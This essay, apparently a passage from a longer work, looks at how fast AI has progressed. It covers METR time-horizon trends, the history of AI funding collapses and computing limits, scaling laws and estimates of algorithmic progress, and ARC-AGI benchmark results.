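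Still, the doublings are not all equal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to check how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the growth before 2025 was therefore easier than it looked. This doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, because the leading models had passed 30 minutes by then.

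A more serious limitation is that nearly all the tasks involve software and have answers a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, with rougher data. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming but grew at a similar rate. Self-driving improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, which is only slightly faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures but noted that they mostly cover programming and mathematics.

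AI performance lags on work that depends on judgement. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's real tasks and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

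Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous even inside AI companies. He compared horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than METR's trend. METR itself warns that real work is messier than test tasks and needs more background knowledge, so some gap is expected. The slower growth weakens the comparison with hardware more than the gap does, although four months is a short record.

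### Where AI was slower

| Measure | Period | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2024 | 2 years |
| Computing per dollar, graphics processors | 2006–2021 | 2.5 years |
| Genomes sequenced per dollar | 2001–2022 | 14 months |
| New drugs per research dollar | 1950–2010 | halved every 9 years |
| Efficiency of algorithms, from Grace's estimate | decades before 2013 | 2 to 4 years |
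| Length of software task AI can do | 2019–early 2025 | 7 months |
| Length of software task AI can do | latest estimate | 3.6 months |

The critics are mostly right about the period before about 2012. Experts thought their fields had moved only a little closer to human ability, while computing per dollar grew many thousandfold. But much of that contrast comes from comparing abilities with prices. When Grace compared gains in efficiency for both, algorithms had improved at perhaps half the rate of hardware or nearly the same rate, and more slowly than that in the contests she trusted most.

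The premise that AI progress is slow is wrong for software tasks since 2019. The length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling several times as fast as transistor counts or computing per dollar. The latest rate is also faster than the average rate at which sequencing costs fell between 2007 and 2011, although in the first of those years the cost halved about every 2.7 months. The margin is less certain than the table suggests, because the hardware and sequencing figures are for a fixed sum of money, whereas AI companies have spent far more on each generation of models. A critic could still argue that AI is slow at the work a breakthrough would require, such as choosing which research question to pursue. METR has only begun to test that kind of judgement, so there is no long record to compare with Moore's law.

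## Why AI research was slow for so long

There are several possible reasons AI research was slow in the decades before about 2012, and only some of them support the critics' case. If researchers lacked an idea that nobody knew how to find, progress could stall again for the same reason. But if they mainly lacked fast computers, the delay is weak evidence of how often good ideas come along, and it should have ended once the computers arrived.

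### Two collapses in funding

AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Its most influential early researchers, including Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, came to favour symbolic methods, in which a program reasons by applying rules that people have written. Others trained simple neural networks. Computers were so expensive that both groups depended on the American military. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the defence agency ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than all other funders in the world combined, and that most of its money went to MIT and Stanford.

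Machine translation lost its funding first, because of a report by a committee known as ALPAC (1966). American agencies had spent about 20 million dollars on machine translation and related work in ten years, according to the report's chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*. The committee cited a test in which people read Russian physics papers in English. Those given raw machine translations read 21 per cent more slowly and understood 29 per cent less than those given human translations. In one project, people corrected the machine's output by hand, which took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. ALPAC concluded that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect". It also found that the country had more translators than it needed, so even a good machine would have met no urgent need.

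In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI. In his survey, which opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he found that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He supported work on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but doubted the value of "Building Robots", his name for research meant to connect the two. As Bushell recounts in *Brain boxes* (2025), British funding for basic AI research quickly dried up. Also in 1973, the US Congress barred ARPA from funding research that had no direct military purpose.

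Haigh disputes the many accounts that call 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest fell. Membership of SIGART, then the main American society for AI researchers, almost tripled from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. He suspects that the famous laboratories suffered most and that their members later wrote the memoirs.

The second collapse was more general. In the 1980s, companies bought "expert systems", which store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply them to new cases. The best known, XCON, worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than 40 million dollars a year. But the rules needed constant maintenance. Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this work, which few other companies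 could afford. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, had also started a large programme, but at the end of 1987 it gave up the programme's main project, a self-driving land vehicle. Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

### Too little computing power

Weak computers may explain why AI research was slow between 1960 and 1990, even though computing became thousands of times cheaper in those years. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) points out that AI researchers used the savings to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Their budgets shrank, their numbers grew, and the computing power available to one AI program hardly changed.

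| Period | Price of a typical AI computer | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | 10 million dollars | about 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | 1 million dollars | about 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | 100,000 dollars | about 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | 10,000 dollars | about 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1997 | a few thousand dollars | over 100 MIPS |

These figures are rounded and not quite consistent. At the rates of improvement Moravec gives, computing per dollar rose about 7,000-fold between 1965 and 1988, while the price of a machine fell a thousandfold. That would make a machine about seven times as powerful after 23 years, which is still very little compared with what the weapons laboratories gained by repeatedly replacing their supercomputers.

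Computer vision needs a lot of computing power. Moravec estimates that 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) is enough to track a white line on a mottled background, but that following a road takes about 100 MIPS, a rough sense of three-dimensional space takes 1,000, and picking out objects in clutter takes 10,000. In 1980, a Stanford robot with roughly 1 MIPS took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. In the early 1990s, robots with 10 MIPS mapped corridors as they moved, and later in the decade experimental vehicles drove themselves across whole countries with little help.

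One would expect this timing if a lack of computing power had been holding robots back. However, other things changed at about the same time. AI researchers had begun to replace strict logic with probability in the late 1980s, which also helps robots interpret unreliable sensors.

Computer chess is a better comparison because its machines kept getting faster throughout the stall. Chess was prestigious enough that large computer companies supported it, and some programs ran on new supercomputers being tested before delivery to weapons laboratories. Between 1956 and 1997, chess programs' ratings rose steadily from about 800, a beginner's level, to more than 2,700. Moravec credits a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine.

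Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned whether progress in chess is good evidence about the rest of AI. He observed that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these subjects because they thought computing power was the limit there, and had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much knowledge a program had. Everything a program needs to know about the world of chess fits in a few pages of rules, so steady progress in chess doesn't show that faster machines would have helped a program understand a newspaper.

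Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most of what people do well is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. This is a good answer to McCarthy, but with it Moravec concedes part of Hanson's point, since a faster computer doesn't by itself provide that knowledge.

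Hanson also asked why, if computing power set the pace, we should not fire most AI researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. Although Moravec was the main advocate of the hardware explanation, he thought AI also needed many people trying out ideas. Many advances depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". In his example, 1,000 researchers would reach human-level AI in year 20. Cutting them to ten, each with a machine costing 10 million dollars a year, would provide enough computing power by year 14, but he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time.

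McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser at Stanford, held nearly the opposite view. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), McCarthy wrote that existing computers were already sufficient for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. No program has come close to human-level AI on anything like a 1970s computer, so nothing so far supports his claim about hardware, but he could still have been right that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

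In two cases, computing power also arrived without the expected ability. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s aimed to build machines that could make enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, but little came of it, as Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator on Moravec's paper, noted. Moravec (2000) himself predicted in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that 5,000 MIPS would be enough for a robot that people could program to do almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2010. By 2004, a university had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed more than 10 trillion operations per second, or roughly 9,000 MIPS per Macintosh, but no such robot existed in 2010. These cases suggest that computing power, though necessary for much of what AI later achieved, was not enough.

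### Too little knowledge, or too little data

By the 1970s, many symbolic researchers had concluded that their programs contained too little knowledge. Lighthill had noticed this too, since the problem-solving programs he reviewed worked only when somebody had built in a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem. A favourite example was the pair of sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To identify "flies" as a verb in the first and a noun in the second, a program seems to need the information that fruit flies exist and time flies don't.

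In the 1980s, the computer scientist Doug Lenat started a project called Cyc to supply such knowledge by hand. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of everyday facts would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. According to Haigh, an industrial consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than 500 million dollars. A team of that size should have finished the encoding in about five years. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it never became the system Lenat had in mind, partly because nobody could make so many facts consistent with one another. This suggests that a shortage of hand-written knowledge was not the main obstacle.

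A group at IBM had meanwhile found another way to supply the knowledge that programs lacked. In the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's team began to build a speech recogniser that estimated from examples how likely each word was to follow another, and used these probabilities to choose between words that sounded alike. It had no built-in rules of grammar or facts about the world. This approach needed a great deal of text, which was hard to find before the web. Haigh describes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) how the team found 100 million words in legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984, the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

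The researchers who said that programs needed knowledge were therefore partly right, but a program could get much of it from data. Learning from data required computing power, so Moravec's explanation applies here too. In 1984, IBM's mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. Statistical methods became standard in language processing only around 1992, when fast processors and large memories had become cheap. Usable dictation on home computers followed by the end of the decade.

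Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in his Edge essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* that data may have been the main limit on AI in general. He compared the ages of the main algorithm and the main dataset at the time of each of six well-known successes.

| Success | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
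| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | under 1 year |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

On average, the algorithm behind a breakthrough was about 18 years old and the dataset less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms for many future breakthroughs may already be published and lack only the right data.

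The comparison can't show that data was the limit, though. The computers in these projects were also new, so a table of hardware ages would look much the same. Moravec, for one, attributed Deep Blue's victory mainly to its speed. People also tend to assemble a dataset when they think a problem is close to being solved, and in that case success would soon follow whether or not data had been the obstacle. The Atari games were decades old, and only the software that let researchers train programs on them was recent. The comparison also covers only six successes and leaves out datasets that led nowhere.

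The column on algorithms is more informative. In all six cases, a version of the main method had existed for at least ten years. The winning programs used "variants" of these methods, some of which may have contained important new ideas. Even so, it is hard to find a success in this list that came soon after someone invented a completely new method.

### Neural networks and the hardware lottery

If useful methods were already in the literature, research may have been slow because researchers worked on the wrong ones. Neural networks are the obvious candidate for a useful method they neglected. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine that the US Navy paid for in the late 1950s, learned to recognise simple images by adjusting 512 weights (the strengths of its connections). In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with one layer of weights could recognise only a limited range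 of patterns. Adding layers removes this limit but makes it unclear which weights to change when the network makes a mistake.

Backpropagation solves this problem by working backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method well known, but Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, traces its invention to 1963 and a reinvention to 1976. Backpropagation was probably a breakthrough in the strict sense, since adjusting weights blindly would have taken far more computing power than anybody had, but most of the field did not notice it for twenty years. The leading AI textbooks of the early 1980s covered only symbolic methods, and one of them dismissed learning in neural networks in two sentences.

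*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that neural networks lost out to symbolic AI for reasons that had little to do with their merits. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software. An ordinary processor is good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another, but it can fetch data from memory only at a limited rate. A neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications, most of which could run at the same time. Symbolic AI suited the machines of the day much better, and the programming languages LISP and Prolog made its logical rules easy to write. Neural network researchers had no comparable language until the 1990s.

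Researchers knew in the early 1980s that neural networks needed computers that could do many things at once. Engineers built several, but most were designed for symbolic programs, and without a mass market they were too expensive to keep improving. In 1992 Moravec tried one of them, a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He rewrote his robot's mapping program for it in half a dozen ways and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

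The solution was the chips made for video games. Drawing a moving scene also takes vast numbers of simple calculations, and gamers had paid for chips that do them in parallel. In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on these graphics processors. Hooker reports that a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

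The same example shows that researchers in the 1970s could not have built modern AI just by choosing neural networks. If each of Google's cores carried out a billion instructions per second, a low estimate for 2012, a machine with 1 MIPS would have needed about 44,000 years to do what all the cores did in a day. Smaller networks were possible much earlier, and one that read handwritten digits was processing bank cheques by 1996. But for most of the period from 1960 to 1990, weak computers probably slowed the field more than the neglect of neural networks did.

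Neglect may have mattered more towards the end. In 2009, Hinton took neural networks to Microsoft for a summer project on transcribing speech. Within months, he and two students had matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade. The necessary data and computers must already have existed, but few people had tried neural networks on them. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how well an idea would have worked on different hardware, so nobody can say how many years the field lost.

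### Money that came and went

The years with plenty of money were not especially productive, so the AI winters alone don't seem to explain the slow progress. Generous military funding in the 1960s paid for the translation systems that disappointed ALPAC. The boom of the 1980s produced thousands of rules that companies then could not maintain. The IBM team got its results outside any AI programme, and the researchers who revived neural networks did much of their work during the second winter, mostly away from the leading AI laboratories. Haigh thinks the winter made research more varied, because people had lost faith in symbolic methods and were willing to try something else.

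The funding cuts were also at least partly a result of slow progress, since ALPAC and Lighthill both pointed to real failures. Lighthill's independence is open to doubt, because Bushell writes that Lighthill was given "quite a strong steer" about what his report should find. But Longuet-Higgins sided with him, even though he was a leading researcher at Edinburgh, the laboratory with the most to lose.

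Funding did matter, because it paid for equipment. The British council was deciding, among other things, whether to buy Edinburgh an expensive American computer of the kind most AI researchers in the United States used. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh department, argued in reply to Lighthill that Britain should spend more on computers for AI. In America, the 1 MIPS stall was largely a result of shrinking budgets. More money for computers might therefore have produced some results sooner, but probably not much sooner. Moravec estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power was worth about seven years, but he was assuming the rapid growth of the late 1990s. In the 1970s, when computing power doubled every two years, it would have been worth about thirteen.

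### Moravec's paradox

Perhaps the problem was much harder than anyone expected. Early researchers had some reason for optimism, since one computer in the 1950s could do the arithmetic of thousands of clerks, and programs soon proved theorems and played board games about as well as a beginner. But when researchers connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms, the machines took hours to find and pick up a few wooden blocks, and often failed. Lighthill reported that even the hand-eye coordination an octopus can learn was proving extremely difficult to reproduce.

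This pattern, in which computers often find it easy to do arithmetic and logic that people find hard, but hard to see and move as people do without thinking, is now known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years to find food and escape danger, so human brains are extremely good at perception and movement. Long arithmetic is a recent skill that they perform very badly. He estimated that the brain uses tens of billions of neurons to handle about one digit per second. If somebody could rewire it into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations per second, it would be a million times faster than an early computer. People had compared computers with the brain at arithmetic, where the brain is weakest, and concluded that the machines were nearly as powerful.

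The paradox explains why the field was overconfident. It also mostly supports the hardware explanation, because it implies that perception needs a lot of computing power. Later progress fits the paradox too. Image and speech recognition improved rapidly once large neural networks could run on fast chips. Physical skills have improved more slowly, and METR's figures still show much slower growth for self-driving than for programming.

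Lighthill pointed to a different kind of difficulty, which he called the "combinatorial explosion". The number of sequences a program has to consider multiplies with each further step of a proof, or each further move a chess program looks ahead. He thought this growth quickly cancelled the benefit of faster machines. Quiggin later made a similar objection. In the 1970s, theorists showed that many of AI's central problems belong to a class for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

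Those results apply to programs that must find the right answer in every case. People can't do that either, but they manage because they have learned from experience which options to ignore, and a program that learns from data can do something similar. The combinatorial explosion therefore explains well why general reasoning programs failed, but it doesn't show that AI research had to remain slow.

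### Successes under other names

Part of the slowness may be an illusion. AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling something AI once it works, and there is some truth in this. After the expert systems boom ended, companies went on automating decisions with written rules but called them "business logic". ARPA had classed speech recognition as AI in the 1970s, but IBM did not use the term for Jelinek's far more successful work. Neural network researchers generally preferred "machine learning" until recently, because the AI winter had given the term "AI" a bad reputation.

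Lighthill's comparison shows how much it could matter whether a system was labelled AI. He thought AI's practical work looked poor beside what ordinary engineers had achieved, citing a British automatic landing system that was safer than a human pilot. The system replaced a highly skilled person at a difficult task, but he counted it as evidence against AI because it used standard control engineering.

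Because labels changed, falling conference attendance and fewer mentions of "artificial intelligence" in books are poor evidence that research had slowed. The changes matter less for Hanson's poll, because he had the experts use the definitions from twenty years earlier, and most of them still reported little progress. Undercounting made AI look worse than it was, but progress was also slow.

### What changed after 2010

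In 2012, AlexNet easily beat programs that specialists had been refining for years. It used a type of neural network that dated from the 1980s. It ran on graphics processors and was trained on images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that researchers had released only a few years before.

Hooker compares such successes to the happy families at the start of *Anna Karenina*, which need many things to go right at once, so one missing ingredient is enough to make an idea fail. This may be why there is some good evidence for almost every explanation of AI's slow progress. In 1990, a researcher with the right network would still have lacked the images and chips. By 2009, as the Microsoft project showed, a researcher with data and fast computers might have lacked only the willingness to try neural networks.

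Events since 2010 best support the explanations that AI research lacked large datasets and cheap parallel computing, since these were the last two ingredients to arrive. Those events also show that the field was wrong to dismiss neural networks. Steadier funding might not have made much difference, since most of it would probably have gone to symbolic research. We also do not know why robots still lag. They may need more data about the physical world, which is harder to collect than text or pictures, or a method that nobody has found.

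This history only partly supports the critics. Some of the most important ideas in AI were already decades old when they succeeded, so the field did not spend half a century waiting for one great idea. But a forecaster in 1990 could not have used that fact. Neural networks were then one of several promising approaches, alongside probabilistic reasoning, artificial evolution and insect-like robots, and the price of computing gave no indication of which would succeed. The forecaster would also have had to guess that the right chips would come from companies trying to improve video games.

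## Whether progress since 2012 came from new ideas or more computing power

AI has improved faster since 2012 than in any earlier period, so these years are the best test of the claim that reaching AGI requires a new idea. The three main advances were AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017, and the "reasoning models" that companies began to release in 2024. Each combined old ideas with something new and led to much better systems once researchers scaled it up.

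### What was new in each advance

AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained such a network to read handwritten digits in 1989. AlexNet's developers added some recent refinements, such as switching off random units during training to stop the network from memorising its examples, but the bigger change was in size. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 10,000 in the 1989 network.

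*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that help separate the effect of better methods from the effect of size. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy retrained LeCun's network at its original size with modern techniques, and its error rate fell by 60 per cent. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019, researchers could match AlexNet with one forty-fourth of the computing power. Methods clearly improved a lot, but a network with 10,000 parameters is still far too small to do what AlexNet did.

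The transformer contained a more important new idea. Most earlier language networks, including a type called the LSTM, read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary. The summary tended to lose distant words, and each step had to wait for the one before, so the networks couldn't take full advantage of graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. In 2014, translation researchers added "attention", which lets a network use any earlier word directly and weigh how relevant it is. The transformer dropped the word-by-word reading and relied on attention instead, so it could process all the words of a training text at once.

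Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Companies train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and by 2022 researchers knew that language models did better when they wrote out their steps, but combining the two on a large scale was new. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes the result as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

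Reasoning training also needed large models, because a model that almost never solves a problem gives the training process almost nothing to reward. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of data it learns from. Ho and colleagues start from one that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

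*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and endless data, because text is not perfectly predictable. Researchers estimate the other constants by training many models and fitting the curve to the results.

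The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Enlarging the model without adding data therefore stops helping after a while. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so developers can work out the best way to divide a given amount of computing between size and data. If they always do this, the error above *E* falls as a power of the computing *C*:

error above *E* ∝ *C*^−γ

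The DeepMind researchers found a γ of about 0.154, which means that ten times more computing leaves 10^−0.154, or 70 per cent, of the error above *E*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a γ of 0.093 from more recent experiments with different data. At that value, the same increase in computing leaves 81 per cent.

| | γ = 0.154 | γ = 0.093 |
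|---|---|---|
| Error left after 10 times more computing | 70 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Error left after 3,000 times more computing | 29 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Extra computing needed to halve the error | 90 times | 1,700 times |

The middle row is roughly what current trends would provide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would be about 3,000 times greater by 2030.

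Scaling laws are the kind of trend that critics say AI software lacks. But they predict a model's loss, and nobody has a formula for which abilities a given loss will bring. Their constants also depend on the training method, so a better method can change the whole curve.

### How much each contributed

Ho and colleagues estimated the contribution of better methods by adding time to the scaling law. They assumed that newer methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and data, and that this effect grows exponentially over time. They fitted this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

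If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more computing. Actual computing grew about a million-fold over the same period, so methods contributed roughly 14 doublings and computing 20. Ho and colleagues also calculated directly how much each factor had reduced the models' errors, and credited 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to scale and the rest to methods. The share due to methods shrank over time. They credit methods with about 19 per cent of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, but only about 7 per cent of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

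The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Companies also improved their methods and enlarged their models at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that they don't, and that the true growth rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's first author, called this criticism "potentially quite devastating" in the Epoch AI article.

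Gundlach and colleagues tried to find which ideas produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements, most of which saved less than half of the computing. Including the change from LSTMs to transformers, the improvements together cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so some of them overlap. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

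They found most of the missing gain by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. They then extended these curves to the amount of computing that the general trend among notable models had reached by 2023, which is less than the very largest models used. This gave the following breakdown:

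| Change | Computing saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The change in the second row corrected an earlier scaling law from OpenAI, which had led developers to make models too large for the amount of data they used. The first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in doublings, and both save more computing power as models get larger.

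The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. LSTMs might also look better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as transformers. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure, and better data might explain the gap.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one idea supplied 72 per cent of the efficiency gain they reconstructed. This fits the critics' view that breakthroughs are rare and important. But the idea became more valuable after 2017 because companies kept using more computing power, so a smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency might mostly have reflected growing budgets.

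The transformer was probably a breakthrough in the strict sense, because more computing would not have been a practical substitute. Replacing it would have taken 352 times as much computing, which equals about four years of growth, since the computing used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. But LSTMs use parallel chips poorly, so training one with that much computing would have taken impractically long.

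### Newer studies

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Among the most advanced models, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance.

Their estimates imply that a model scoring 50 per cent would score 69 per cent with ten times more computing. Methods shared across the field improved by a factor of 7.5 over the period, enough to raise the same model from 50 to 67 per cent. The computing used for the best model grew almost 5,000-fold, enough to raise the example model from 50 to about 95 per cent.

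Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the computing needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold. Mertens and colleagues also found that some models used computing more than 40 times as efficiently as others from the same company. But the data end in March 2025, and the formula for the amount of computing was designed for learning from text, so the study provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

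Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of better training text and better model designs separately, which earlier studies had mostly not done. They trained small models using combinations of a published design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text improved the models as much as 12 times more computing would have, and better designs as much as 3.7 times more. Most of the newer text came from the same crawl of the web, so the gain came largely from extracting and filtering it more carefully. One recent collection, for example, uses a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

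Filtering text is useful, but it isn't a breakthrough in the strict sense. If this result holds for large models, much of what people call algorithmic progress was closer to engineering. Patel and Han doubt that it fully holds, because a small model has little capacity to spare for low-quality text, whereas a large one may benefit from almost any additional text. The models tested were also too small to show the advantages of designs that work best at scale.

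### Why nobody can divide the credit exactly

Computing power and new methods multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit for progress between them. For example, the transformer and the computing power used to train it each made the other more valuable.

Some ideas let people use more computing power rather than save it. Patel and Han give as examples changes that keep training stable in very large models or prevent the chips from running out of memory. A comparison of small models shows almost no benefit from these ideas, although the largest models might not exist without them.

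Finding good ideas also takes computing power. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite probably happens too, so researchers may have discarded ideas that would have worked in a larger model. Even with the transformer, researchers needed larger and larger experiments to show how well it worked.

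*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might have found ways to get more out of small training runs. In that case, Gundlach and colleagues' result describes the path the field took, and progress without more computing power might be faster than the result implies.

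Reasoning models make it even harder to separate the effects of new ideas and computing power. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less computing power for training than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up the later stages of training, on a smaller model. A new method thus reduced the need for one kind of scaling, but OpenAI then used more computing power to scale up that method.

The evidence since 2012 suggests that progress depended on new ideas as well as computing power. Companies would have got much less from their chips without the transformer and reasoning training. Results also kept improving between the main ideas, through larger models and better data.

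### The ARC-AGI tests

Critics have often named a particular ability that larger models would not acquire. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, shapes and objects, so knowing many facts doesn't help.

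*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on the ARC puzzles stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, while language models grew enormously. Then researchers began using much more computing power on each puzzle. The best open-source entry in that year's competition scored 53.5 per cent by continuing to train its network during the test. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 also did well, at a cost of about 4,500 dollars per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent for about 12 dollars per puzzle.

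A new method closed this gap, but it worked by using more computing power. One network with only 7 million parameters reached 45 per cent, which suggests that model size had not been the main obstacle.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles whose rules combine several steps. Vahdati and colleagues found that every type of system did much worse on it, and took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations". But *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the competition, where programs have to run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026.

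*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, a system that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an openly available language model write programs that might solve a puzzle and test them on the examples, and another agent revises the answers. To fit the model onto four modest chips, Frieder removed parts of it and stored its numbers less precisely. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices rather than to any single one.

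ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level with no more actions than a typical person needs. On games that developers can't see in advance, the best scores rose very quickly:

| 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51 per cent |
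| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 per cent |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7 per cent |
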